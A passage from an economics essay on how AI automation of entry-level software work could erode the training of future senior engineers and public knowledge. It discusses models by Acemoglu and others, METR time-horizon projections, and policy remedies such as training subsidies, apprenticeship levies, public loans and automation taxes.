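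In the model, when learning by doing matters enough, the economy can settle into two states. In one, people do many tasks and learn fast. They are in no hurry to become managers, so managers' wages are high and ordinary workers' wages are low, which gives firms less reason to automate. In the other, people learn little, workers cost more and firms automate widely, which leaves people few tasks to learn from. At the extreme, firms automate every entry-level task and learning stops. Falling AI prices improve the first state and worsen the second. Workers are better off in the first, but firms' profits are nearly the same in both, so firms have little reason to try to move from one to the other. The model shows that the second state is possible, but it does not predict which state an industry will reach.

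Public knowledge could decline in a similar way. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) separates general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge about one person's own situation. Effort produces both. An engineer who spends an afternoon on a strange database error fixes one system and may also post an explanation that helps thousands of strangers. If an agent fixes the error, the engineer has no reason to spend the afternoon on it, and the explanation is never written. In the paper's model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if agents are accurate enough and people readily cut their effort, even though everyone gets good advice along the way.

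The decline of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, gives some support for the first step. New questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer*. The decline began before language models and accelerated after ChatGPT's release. But fewer public questions do not prove that engineers know less, and agents can discover things themselves by running code. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI generates some knowledge without people, they find that general knowledge settles above zero.

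Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, in which older people can teach younger ones, and argues that including them would change its results on stability. The objection is fair for a software team with seniors and juniors, but it gives little reassurance if firms stop hiring juniors.

### Whether firms will still need human experts

All of these models assume that the economy will keep needing skilled people. Ide considers the possibility that AI makes some expertise obsolete, but expects that people will still be needed to judge when AI output is reliable. For a junior hired today, this would need to be true in about 2031, when they would be experienced.

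METR's trend in AI time horizons is the best reason to doubt that a shortage of senior engineers would matter. If time horizons kept growing at their current rate, they would reach about 2,700 hours (more than a year of full-time work) in November 2028 and about 28,000 hours (some 14 years) a year later. A junior who started this month would then have three years' experience. Agents' judgment is improving too, and if this continued, firms would not need the senior engineers they had failed to train.

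The argument that engineers will still be needed is based on parts of the job that METR's tasks leave out, such as handling vague requests and taking responsibility for failures. OpenAI's agents also do much worse on the company's own research tasks than METR's time horizons would suggest.

*The Capability Transfer*, revised in October 2026, projects when a shortage of seniors would develop if experts remain necessary. In its main scenario, junior numbers reach their lowest point in 2027, and senior numbers fall below what firms need in 2032. The unfilled need amounts to 1.5% of all tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Junior numbers recover sooner than senior numbers because juniors with AI take over work that once needed a senior, at about a third of the cost. The dates depend on how quickly AI absorbs senior know-how, which nobody has measured and which the paper describes as its weakest number.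 They illustrate how slowly a shortage could build, and METR's trend would overtake all but the first of them.

The five-year example shows how confident one would have to be. Suppose agents make senior engineers redundant after the junior's second year. Training has then cost $110,000 and returns nothing. If experts are still needed, the industry and its engineers gain $30,000 over five years. Training therefore pays, on average, only if the chance that experts will still be needed is at least

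110/(110 + 30) = 79%

That figure is high partly because the example stops after the fifth year. If the engineer's sixth to tenth years are each worth $60,000, the gain is $330,000 and the required chance falls to 25%. Accounting for interest and for people who leave software altogether would raise it again. Someone who thinks agents will probably replace seniors could still reasonably support training some juniors, but would find it much harder to justify training as many as before.

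### What governments could do

A subsidy for junior jobs is the most direct remedy. In the five-year example, about $39,000 per hire would let the firm break even. If half of the subsidised firms would have hired a junior anyway, the government pays about $78,000 for each additional one. Ide's model implies that the money should go to places with good mentors, since training can get worse even if the total number of jobs stays the same. Officials can't easily judge mentors, but they could track how many of a firm's former juniors hold senior jobs five years later, wherever they work. Basing the subsidy on that number would also reward firms for training people who leave.

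Ide suggests public support for apprenticeships and for programmes modelled on medical residencies. A levy on all employers can pay for these, so that firms that don't train share the cost. The United Kingdom has charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017, at 0.5% of pay above £3 million a year. Employers in England can spend it on existing staff as well as beginners, which weakens its effect on entry-level hiring. In January 2026, England stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for most people aged 22 or over, to direct more of the money to younger people.

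Public loans would help juniors pay for training they cannot otherwise afford. In the earlier example of a firm whose agents do the routine tickets, replacing the junior's lost salary for a year would take a loan of $66,000. A government can collect repayments through the tax system and excuse people on low incomes, which private lenders cannot do as easily. Taxpayers would carry the risk that agents replace senior engineers before the borrowers have repaid.

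A tax on automation is harder to design. Afrouzi and colleagues find that the best policy in their model is a tax on profits from automating existing tasks, combined with a subsidy at the same rate for spending on new ones. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage the new work that juniors could learn from. In software, a firm can use the same AI subscription to close routine tickets and to help a senior engineer prototype a new product, and a tax office could hardly tell the two uses apart.

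The most drastic proposal comes from the model of public knowledge. A policy summary from the MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and work, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Capping the accuracy of coding agents would mean deliberately leaving more mistakes for people to find. Senior engineers would spend more hours checking, and some mistakes would still reach customers. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Paying engineers to publish explanations of hard problems would be a cheaper first step and would do no damage if the model turned out to be wrong.
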